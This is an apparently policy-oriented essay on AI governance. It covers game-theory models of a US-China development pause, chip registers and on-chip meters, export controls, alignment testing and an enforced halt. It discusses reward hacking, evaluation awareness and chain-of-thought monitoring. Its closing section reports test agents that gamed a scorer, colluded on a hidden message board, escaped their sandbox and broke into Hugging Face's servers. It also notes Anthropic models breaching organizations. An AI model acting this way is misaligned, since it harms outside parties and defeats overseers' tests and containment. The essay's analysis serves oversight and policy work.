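Gan models the two countries' choice as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, even though both do better if both keep it than if both break it. Each country values survival at 1 and full control over the outcome at 4. A country that advances alone gets full control, and otherwise the two share it equally. The perceived risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, while advancing alone is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

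In the full table, the leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A country does better by advancing whether its rival pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). Both therefore race and get 1.0 each, less than half the 2.5 each would get if both paused.

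The incentives change if governments think that even a lone winner would be in great danger. Under the same formula, advancing against a paused rival is worth less than 2.5 once the perceived risk of advancing alone exceeds 34%. A joint pause is then stable without inspectors, but so is a race, since neither country wants to be the only one to pause. Convincing both governments of the danger that Rendall and colleagues describe could therefore help as much as inspections.

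At lower levels of perceived danger, an agreement needs verification. Suppose inspectors catch a secret advance in time with probability q, and the other country then resumes development, so that the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if

3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q ≤ 2.5

which requires q to be at least 32%. The threat to resume is believable because resuming is worth 1.0 to the other country and waiting only 0.6.

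A government might not accept a 32% chance of detection. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. To reduce its chance of success to 10%, inspectors would have to find violations six times as fast. At the monitoring cost that Gan assumes, this would cost each country 5.2 units, far more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. Protecting against a government that misjudges its interests would therefore cost much more than deterring a rational one.

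### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Inspectors must find a violation within w months to leave time for a response. If they find violations at a rate of m per month, their chance of finding one in time is 1 − exp(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w, so inspectors with less time must monitor more intensively. Each country loses 27 × m from monitoring and gains 1.5 from cooperating, so neither will accept a rate above about 0.056 findings per month. Inspectors must therefore have at least 6.9 months to find a violation.

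Capabilities stay fixed during a pause, but in Gan's example compute continues to double every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up sooner:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
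| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0 to each country, so both would rather race than pay for the monitoring needed at month 24. The agreement can last only 18.9 months, or 10.9 if the leader needs two months to resume development. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research extends the agreement to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. The AI Futures Project has proposed a joint pause from 2035 to 2040, which is much longer than any of these periods.

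These dates come from invented payoffs, and some assumptions change them greatly. When Gan replaces the governments' perceived risks with the model's much higher ones, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting even after catching a cheater, so its threat does not deter cheating. The agreement then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The example also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. If the decisive step is instead being first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, the follower's cheating fails, because the leader still gets there first after the pause.

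The benefit of a long pause is just as uncertain. A joint 24-month pause reduces the risk of catastrophe to 7% if the first country to finish development somehow ends the danger for both. If each country remains dangerous until it has finished its own development, the risk is 79%, hardly lower than in a race.

Still, the reason for the decline seems right. If compute grows during a pause, the visible gap in capability becomes a worse guide to how quickly somebody could cheat. An agreement that also limited new chips would slow the decline, and one that froze the stock of chips would stop the part caused by growing compute. That would be expensive, because companies use the same chips to serve their customers, but the few firms that make advanced chips could help enforce it.

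Export controls can lengthen or shorten such an agreement. In the example, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed at the same capability. If that rises to 42%, and the follower copies less so that its initial speed stays the same, the agreement lasts 2.5 months instead of 18.9. A follower with few chips therefore makes agreement easier. But if the leader would also win 60% of control in a race instead of 50%, the agreement lasts only 2.9 months, because the follower gains less by cooperating and has more reason to cheat. Chip restrictions could plausibly have both effects at once.

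### Counting chips and looking inside data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international agreement into rules, an institution to enforce them, and technical ways to check compliance. For rules about compute, the checks could begin with a register of AI chips. Manufacturers would record each chip, its owner would declare its location, and inspectors would compare the declarations with what they found. A missing chip would be a warning even if nobody knew how it was being used. But the register would start with large gaps, because smugglers and buyers who concealed their identities have already hidden many chips.

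Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. Inspectors could also examine data centres' power use, network traffic and records of training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how ready each one is. Cloud companies' billing records are already usable. Software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but this result comes from settings where operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work.

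A meter on the chip would give better evidence. One design puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip to count computation against a licensed allowance. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. Another design uses a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to check everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but a single failure could defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The cheapest option is to adapt counters that the H100 already has, but engineers designed these to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined adversary.

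None of the metering designs exists as a working prototype for this purpose. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years and wide deployment another 4 years. The mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature, and chipmaking may become less concentrated before they are ready. Ansari thinks the realistic aim is a chip that shows signs of tampering, as seals do in nuclear inspections, since a state could eventually defeat any physical protection.

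Decoupling would make verification harder. If China buys most of its chips from American designers that use TSMC, those designers can build in meters and provide sales records for the register. If China makes its own, verification requires it to let inspectors into its factories and accept meters on chips it designed. Verification would still be possible, but it would depend much more on China's consent.

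Even well-designed inspections carry a security risk, because a data centre may hold military work or valuable model weights. Gan notes that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten security. The game leaves this risk out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic adds that inspections for earlier arms treaties took decades to develop.

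### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. At the Washington summit that followed, they formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

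An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other without orders. According to a Chinese account, Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the next dialogue should settle which events count as major risks, how soon a government must report them, and what happens if it doesn't. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

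Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This addresses one of the dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

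udn reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next AI dialogue, but it is unclear whether the meeting took place. Nothing the governments have announced so far limits training, chips or the speed of development. Trump has also said that he opposes any international regulation that would control or stifle the technology. The talks are therefore about managing crises, and a joint pause like the one in Gan's model is still a long way off.

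### When control of chips calms the race

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, companies headquartered outside the United States now need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in foreign data centres, as INF Tech did in Indonesia.

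China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and it has strong ones available. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November. Xi still met Trump, and China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted by NDTV, thinks the threat of further controls gives China a reason to protect its relationship with Trump. This is the best recent evidence that pressure can help diplomacy, though it shows only that one new restriction didn't end the talks within a week.

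The strongest evidence for the other side is China's weak demand for Nvidia's H200, the best AI chip it can buy with a licence. Bessent told CNBC that orders were few because China was trying to build its own chips. Threatening to withhold the H200 therefore puts little pressure on China. Export controls explain only part of this effort, since China would probably have wanted its own chip industry anyway. Bessent also thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind". If he is right, an offer of better American chips would still be attractive.

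Offering to sell China advanced chips during a joint pause could make the agreement more stable, because the United States could cut off the supply if inspectors caught China cheating. Suppose losing the supply reduced China's payoff after being caught from 1.0 to 0.5 in Gan's game. The necessary chance of detection would fall from 32% to 26%, and the minimum response time would fall from 6.9 to 5.4 months, so the agreement could last more than 24 months instead of 18.9. These numbers are only an illustration, and the additional chips would also help China catch up faster if it cheated. The United States also can't use this threat if it already refuses to sell China the chips.

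Denying China chips indefinitely is therefore most useful when the leading state is using the time for safety and no agreement is likely. It is most likely to intensify the race when American officials describe it as a way to win, because China then has little reason to expect that restraint would restore its access to chips. A better policy would keep the current limits on the most advanced chips but state what China could do to have them relaxed, beginning with registering chips and allowing inspections of data centres. Trump has suggested that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. If those sales came without inspections, the United States would give up one of its best sources of leverage without getting a concession in return.

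## What control of the companies can do about misalignment

A slower race, or a longer lead over China, gives developers more time, but someone still has to work out how to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intended. Misuse is easier to regulate because developers already know many of the useful precautions. A government can require identity checks, classifiers and account monitoring, then inspect companies to confirm that they have them. Nobody yet knows which precautions would reliably prevent misalignment in a highly capable system, or how to prove afterwards that they had worked.

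A government that controls the companies could require tests, pay for safety research or make companies do it, slow development to give researchers more time, or ban the training of dangerous systems. Tests help only if they reveal the problem, research helps only if it produces methods that work, and delay helps only if people use the time well. A ban could work even if none of these conditions are met, but almost everyone would have to obey it.

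### Why a careful company could still fail

Automated training sets the hundreds of billions or trillions of weights that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, either. Even an inspector with full access to the weights couldn't read the model's aims from them.

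Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI and want a long halt to development, point to easier problems that developers have tried hard to solve but haven't. Jailbreaks still get past models' safeguards. Models also "reward hack", which means finding an unintended way to score well, for example by altering the test that a program is supposed to pass. A company that can't stop its model from cheating at programming has little basis for promising how a far more capable one will behave, though these failures don't prove that the harder problems can't be solved.

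Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small by making the right choices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but doubts that the theory will hold for superintelligence.

The disagreement matters a great deal for regulation. Let c be the chance that a company causes a disaster by neglecting known precautions, and k the chance that the best known methods fail even when a company applies them perfectly. If the two are independent, the total risk is

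1 − (1 − c)(1 − k)

Strict rules can reduce c, but only new knowledge can reduce k. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 30% and k is 10%. The total risk is 37%, and rules that eliminate all carelessness cut it by nearly three quarters, to 10%. If k is 50%, the same rules cut the risk by less than a quarter, from 65% to 50%. Someone who agrees with Amodei about k should therefore expect much more from ordinary regulation than someone who agrees with MIRI. Having several careful companies also wouldn't help much if they all relied on the same faulty method.

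### What alignment tests can reveal

At least some alignment tests detect real faults, and at least one company has acted on them. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model it had planned to release the following month, because of what it found in testing. In *AI #188*, thezvi attributes the decision to alignment failures, and Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

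OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model. The tests made people safer if OpenAI corrected the cause of the bad behaviour before that release, but if it only trained the model until the behaviour stopped appearing in tests, the fault may still be there.

A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one. Suppose that a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and that a test catches 80% of misaligned models without ever failing a good one. After a pass, the chance of misalignment is

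(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8)

or about 5%. If the test catches only 30% of misaligned models, the chance after a pass is about 15%, hardly better than before. The regulator sees the same pass in both cases and has no direct way to learn which kind of test it has.

Tests will probably get worse, because models increasingly show evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki expects evaluation awareness to rise further and the main current forms of alignment auditing to degrade. This forecast deserves some weight because a developer gains little by admitting that it will understand its products less well.

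Monitoring a model during use could catch problems that tests miss. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this "chain of thought" for signs of deception. But OpenAI reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Pachocki suggests that developers agree on a capability limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. This kind of rule is useful because it makes further capability gains depend on a research result, whereas a deadline could pass without one.

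Amodei's proposed law would give tests more force. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally, and before releasing it. Authorities could block training or deployment if a model reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security. The earlier assessments are important because a misaligned model can do harm inside the company that built it before it is released.

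An authority with these powers would still need to know when to use them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that translating benchmark results into a level of risk is hard, and that setting clear red lines is harder. An official can easily justify blocking a model that has attacked its own monitoring system, but most decisions will concern models that have passed every test. The best rule available may be to make each company explain how it would know if its model were misaligned, and to pay outside experts to look for flaws in the explanation. Pachocki wants developers to agree on norms for this kind of scrutiny by the time they first use the next generation of models.

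### Paying for safety research

A government could also try to reduce k by making companies do more safety research. It could easily mandate the money and compute for this. Anthropic has recently moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work from teams such as pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text). Mynavi News reports that more than 100 further transfers are under way. A law could require every frontier developer to do something similar, so that no company fell behind its competitors by doing it alone.

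The best estimate of what such a law might achieve comes from another of Gan's models, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The model starts with a laboratory that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Any extra compute for it has to come from customers or capability research.

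If the compute comes from serving customers, they get a slower or more limited service, and capability advances on the same dates as before. Taking the compute from capability research slows progress at the frontier, but the pace varies with the square root of the compute share, so halving the share reduces the pace to 71% of what it was. The slower pace gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate before each new level of capability. But it also adds months during which people are using dangerous models, and by itself it doesn't make each new level less dangerous.

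Gan considers a rule under which customers give up about 2.1 months' worth of services, measured at the average rate they would have received during the takeoff period. If the laboratory spends the freed compute on safety, with the greatest effort early on, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the assumed danger is lower. Early research helps more because it protects against everything that comes later. At this budget, the best rule Gan tested that could also cut capability research lowered the probability by less than one further percentage point.

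Whether extra compute for safety should come from capability research or from customers depends partly on how a company uses its chips. At least 73% of one frontier developer's compute spending in 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its accounts. Gan calculates that when research takes more than about 64% of a company's compute, drawing the extra safety compute from capability research sacrifices less than drawing it from customers, even if customers could use every chip that the research would later free. A company like that could increase its safety work considerably before its customers noticed.

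These results depend on assumptions about risk and, above all, on the assumption that safety research works. In Gan's model, more compute reliably produces more safety knowledge, which reliably reduces the danger. Dedicated compute achieves relatively little where much of the safety progress would happen without it. If the field mainly lacks a good idea about how to specify or verify a machine's aims, a company could devote a quarter of its chips to safety and still not find one.

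A mandate is also hard to enforce. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to alignment over four years. It later disbanded its Superalignment team. An auditor could check whether a company had spent the required share, but would find it harder to judge whether the work was alignment research. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product. Gan finds that this kind of spillover undermines a fixed spending rule more than uncertainty about how productive safety research will be does.

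Developers hope to speed up alignment research mainly by having AI systems do it. Scher and colleagues think this might work if companies were much more cautious than they are now, but they have two doubts. First, early systems may not be able to solve such difficult problems quickly, and building more capable ones increases the danger that the research is meant to remove. Second, the systems would already have to be aligned, or people would have to get honest work out of misaligned ones.

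Automation may also help capability research more than alignment research, because capability results are easier to check. If an AI system proposes a more efficient way to train models, engineers can train a small model and measure the gain, but nobody can safely run the decisive experiment on a proposal for keeping a superintelligence aligned. Pachocki believes AI could produce many rapid advances in pretraining as early as 2027. He expects it to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough for developers to use the full acceleration.

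### Whether an extra year or two would be enough

Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk depends on how much researchers can learn in that time. He is optimistic because current models can act as agents, deceive people and cheat, so researchers can now study the faults they want to correct. He compares earlier alignment work to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

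The comparison is also a problem for his plan. If researchers learned little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they may learn little about superintelligence from today's models. Then the most valuable delay would come late, when companies have systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones. But this is also when a mistake would do the most damage and the temptation to continue would be greatest, so a government that planned to wait until then would take a large risk.

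The value of a delay also depends on how fast development is going. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. If a dangerous capability was 24 months away at the old pace, it is 12 months away at the new one, and a year's delay only restores the original date. Safety researchers would be better off than before only if their own work had also sped up.

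Some research also has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on the result of the one before. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether alignment might need 10 to 30 years of such work. If a problem would take Y years at today's pace, people must do a share q of the work at ordinary speed, and AI makes the rest m times faster, then the time needed is

Y × (q + (1 − q)/m)

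A 20-year problem would take 5.6 years if people had to do 20% of the work at ordinary speed (q) and help made the rest 10 times faster (m). Even unlimited help with the rest would leave 4 years. If people had to do only 5% of the work, with m still at 10, the time would fall to 2.9 years, and an extra year or two could determine whether the work succeeds. Nobody knows the right values of q and m. A short delay is a reasonable bet if alignment mostly requires running many experiments, but a poor one if it needs several conceptual breakthroughs.

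Capability research can also continue during a delay. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is continuing small-scale research and development during its delay of at least six weeks. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, six weeks of improvements in methods would have the same effect as about 14% more compute. A year of improvements would have the same effect as three times as much compute, so the first model a company trained after a year's delay might be considerably more capable than the one it had postponed.

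Delaying large training runs therefore gains some time, but part of it is lost later. To keep the whole gain, a government would have to restrict capability research during the delay, limit the size of the first training run afterwards, or refuse permission to resume until the company could show better safety methods. Anthropic has said it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Making the decision to resume depend on results is sensible, but Anthropic judges the results itself.

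### An enforced halt

The strongest argument that control of a few suppliers matters for misalignment is that control of chips could prevent misaligned superintelligence even if nobody ever learned how to align one, which companies don't yet know how to do. Building such a system takes a great deal of computing power, at least with current methods, so a coalition that controlled the chips could stop everyone from trying. One goal of the MIRI Technical Governance Team is to ensure that governments could shut down dangerous development if they broadly agreed on the need.

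Scher and colleagues, members of this team, have drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce a halt. Companies could freely train models using up to 10²² operations, but would need approval and monitoring for runs of up to 10²⁴. The agreement would prohibit larger runs. People could still use existing models. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

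The limit on chips helps enforce the ban on large training runs. The largest permitted private cluster has 16 H100s. With the chip speed and 30% utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assumed, it could complete a run of 10²² operations, the threshold for monitoring, in 24 days, but would need 6.7 years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. Its owner could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but could hardly train a prohibited model alone.

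The coalition would have to act before anyone had trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett, also at MIRI, points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte, and developers save many copies during training, so a company that deleted every copy might still be unable to prove it. Once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters to make sure nobody used it. Barnett counts models that could automate AI research as dangerous, since they could help build something worse.

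The halt would also have to cover research. If the computation required for a given capability kept falling at the same 3-fold yearly rate, a capability that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² after 4.2 years, within reach of a private cluster of 16 chips. Scher and colleagues therefore want to prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could protect whistleblowers. Even if the ban fully succeeded, governments would still have to deal with the methods that companies have already discovered and kept secret.

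Every frontier developer would have to stop building general models of the kind it now sells, because the upper limit is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations that went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Scher and colleagues admit the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, harm industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They consider this worthwhile because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. In a 2023 survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who thinks the chance is closer to one in ten thousand could reasonably reject the halt.

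The halt might also have to last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it after alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and experts agreed that their methods worked. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. The halt prevents a disaster without any knowledge of alignment, but ending it safely requires that knowledge. Meanwhile, researchers would have to work mostly with models no more capable than today's. If Amodei's comparison with bacteria applies to these models too, researchers could wait a long time for the evidence they need.

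Evasion gets more dangerous the longer a halt lasts. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without worldwide enforcement, would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. States could also run secret projects, and researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections. Barnett accepts that the most extreme cases might call for military force. Enforcing the agreement could then start a war, and the countries enforcing it would have to judge from incomplete intelligence whether the threat was real.

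Neither of the leading companies that have called for slower development supports a halt, though Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. An American ban would not bind Chinese developers, so it alone could not achieve what MIRI wants.

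Governments can prepare for a halt without deciding to have one. Barnett recommends that they find out where AI chips are, require new chips to report their location, keep chipmaking concentrated, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres rather than own it. A faulty monitoring device can be replaced, but some changes that would make a halt impossible, such as the spread of a more efficient training method, are very hard to undo. Barnett also warns that nobody knows when a halt would become impossible. These preparations are much easier to justify than the halt itself, since they would be useful even to a government that thinks alignment will probably be easy.

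### Limits for systems that are already aligned

OpenAI has proposed a capability limit for a different reason. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. For example, an AI might honestly try to manage a country's economy well, but produce plans too complicated for any official to evaluate. Officials could still approve or reject the plans, but they couldn't tell which they should do and would probably approve almost everything.

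If Altman and Brockman are right, solving alignment would not be enough. thezvi similarly argues in *AI #197* that strong forces would push people to hand decisions to an aligned superintelligence, and that the known alternatives all look worse in some way. A company that waited for people to review each decision would lose business to one that didn't. Only a limit that applied to all companies could relieve that pressure, and control of a few companies might provide one.

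OpenAI wants such limits to rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold, and the criteria for the first would concern whether people can monitor the models. In a separate post, described in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman says he expects monitoring and alignment to limit progress for now, and the gap between AI and people to become the main question soon afterwards.

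The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, the logarithm of perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower L means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, e^(−L) is the typical probability that the model gives to the right token (strictly, the geometric mean). OpenAI published these values, which it measured on its own internal code:

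| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next stage | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Small reductions in models' prediction error have come with very large changes in ability, and nobody knew in advance which ability would appear at which level of error. This is a good reason to watch the error closely, but it also makes the error hard to use as a limit. A regulator that allowed an error of 0.72 and prohibited 0.70 couldn't say what it was preventing.

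Perplexity also doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same. Nearly all the progress between them came from the later stages of training and the shift to models that reason before answering. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, and OpenAI would use perplexity together with other evaluations.

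Companies are also hard to compare, because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the test text is OpenAI's private code, so outsiders can't check the company's figures. A government agency could reduce both problems by keeping its own secret collection of new text and measuring how well models predict it per character. The agency would still have to decide how any score relates to human understanding, which is what OpenAI says the limit is for. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, so it doesn't show whether a person could follow the model's plans.

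The proposal leaves the hardest decisions open. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders thought stopping superintelligence would take a worldwide surveillance regime and that even this might not work, according to Tiền Phong's *OpenAI kêu gọi kìm hãm trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2023). Their new proposal would run into the same difficulty as soon as a developer outside the agreement approached the limit. The American companies would then have to exceed the limit themselves or persuade their government to stop the other developer, which would require much the same control over chips as MIRI's halt.

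## Accidents inside the leading laboratories

Limiting frontier AI to a few companies still leaves those companies training, testing and using the most capable systems. Their staff may work with a model for months before any customer sees it, often with fewer safeguards than the public version will have. Some models never go on sale. If one of these systems causes a serious accident, it will probably happen at a company that the government has allowed to keep developing frontier AI.

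Most existing rules take effect too late to prevent accidents inside the laboratories. The EU AI Act generally does not cover research and testing on a model before its provider puts it on the market. California's SB 53 goes further and requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. But the developers carry out these assessments themselves, and the law gives the state no power to stop the work.

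### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a flaw in software and use it to break in. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the AI agents worked in closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release.

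Many of the 898 tasks in the test were probably impossible. Of these tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents looked for ways to get a passing score without solving the tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to work in isolation, discovered an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for information about the test.

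OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents attacked another company. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have prevented the attack. The agents had found a way to produce passing answers within hours, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. They attacked the other company to get around this check, which, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built.

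They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. Amodei calls the economic damage minimal, though he fears more capable agents. One of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

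OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July an alert about other activity by the agents led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July its staff connected the agents to the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

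### Two months of warnings

The behaviour had begun by 8 May, when an agent with a spreadsheet task that it could not complete offline tried to reach the internet. By 26 May other agents had reached it, and around then an internal team saw some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue.

A week later the agents' activity crashed a software service that many of OpenAI's research projects shared. OpenAI took the service offline and found that agents had gained administrator access to it. It corrected the flaws it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

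Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. It also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July or understand its importance. Other employees had seen agents using a message board in May, but that information had not reached the people who most needed it.

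Training had made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that a model had sometimes been rewarded for cheating, such as copying a reference answer it was not supposed to see, and that such cheating became more common as training went on. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

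But OpenAI already had precautions that would probably have helped. In its preliminary experiments after the incident, giving the models the instructions and software from its customer coding product reduced their tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Much of the risk therefore came from leaving out known precautions, which regulation can address. A company sometimes has to turn off some safeguards to measure what a model can do, but then it needs much stronger barriers around the test.

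### Similar accidents elsewhere

Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

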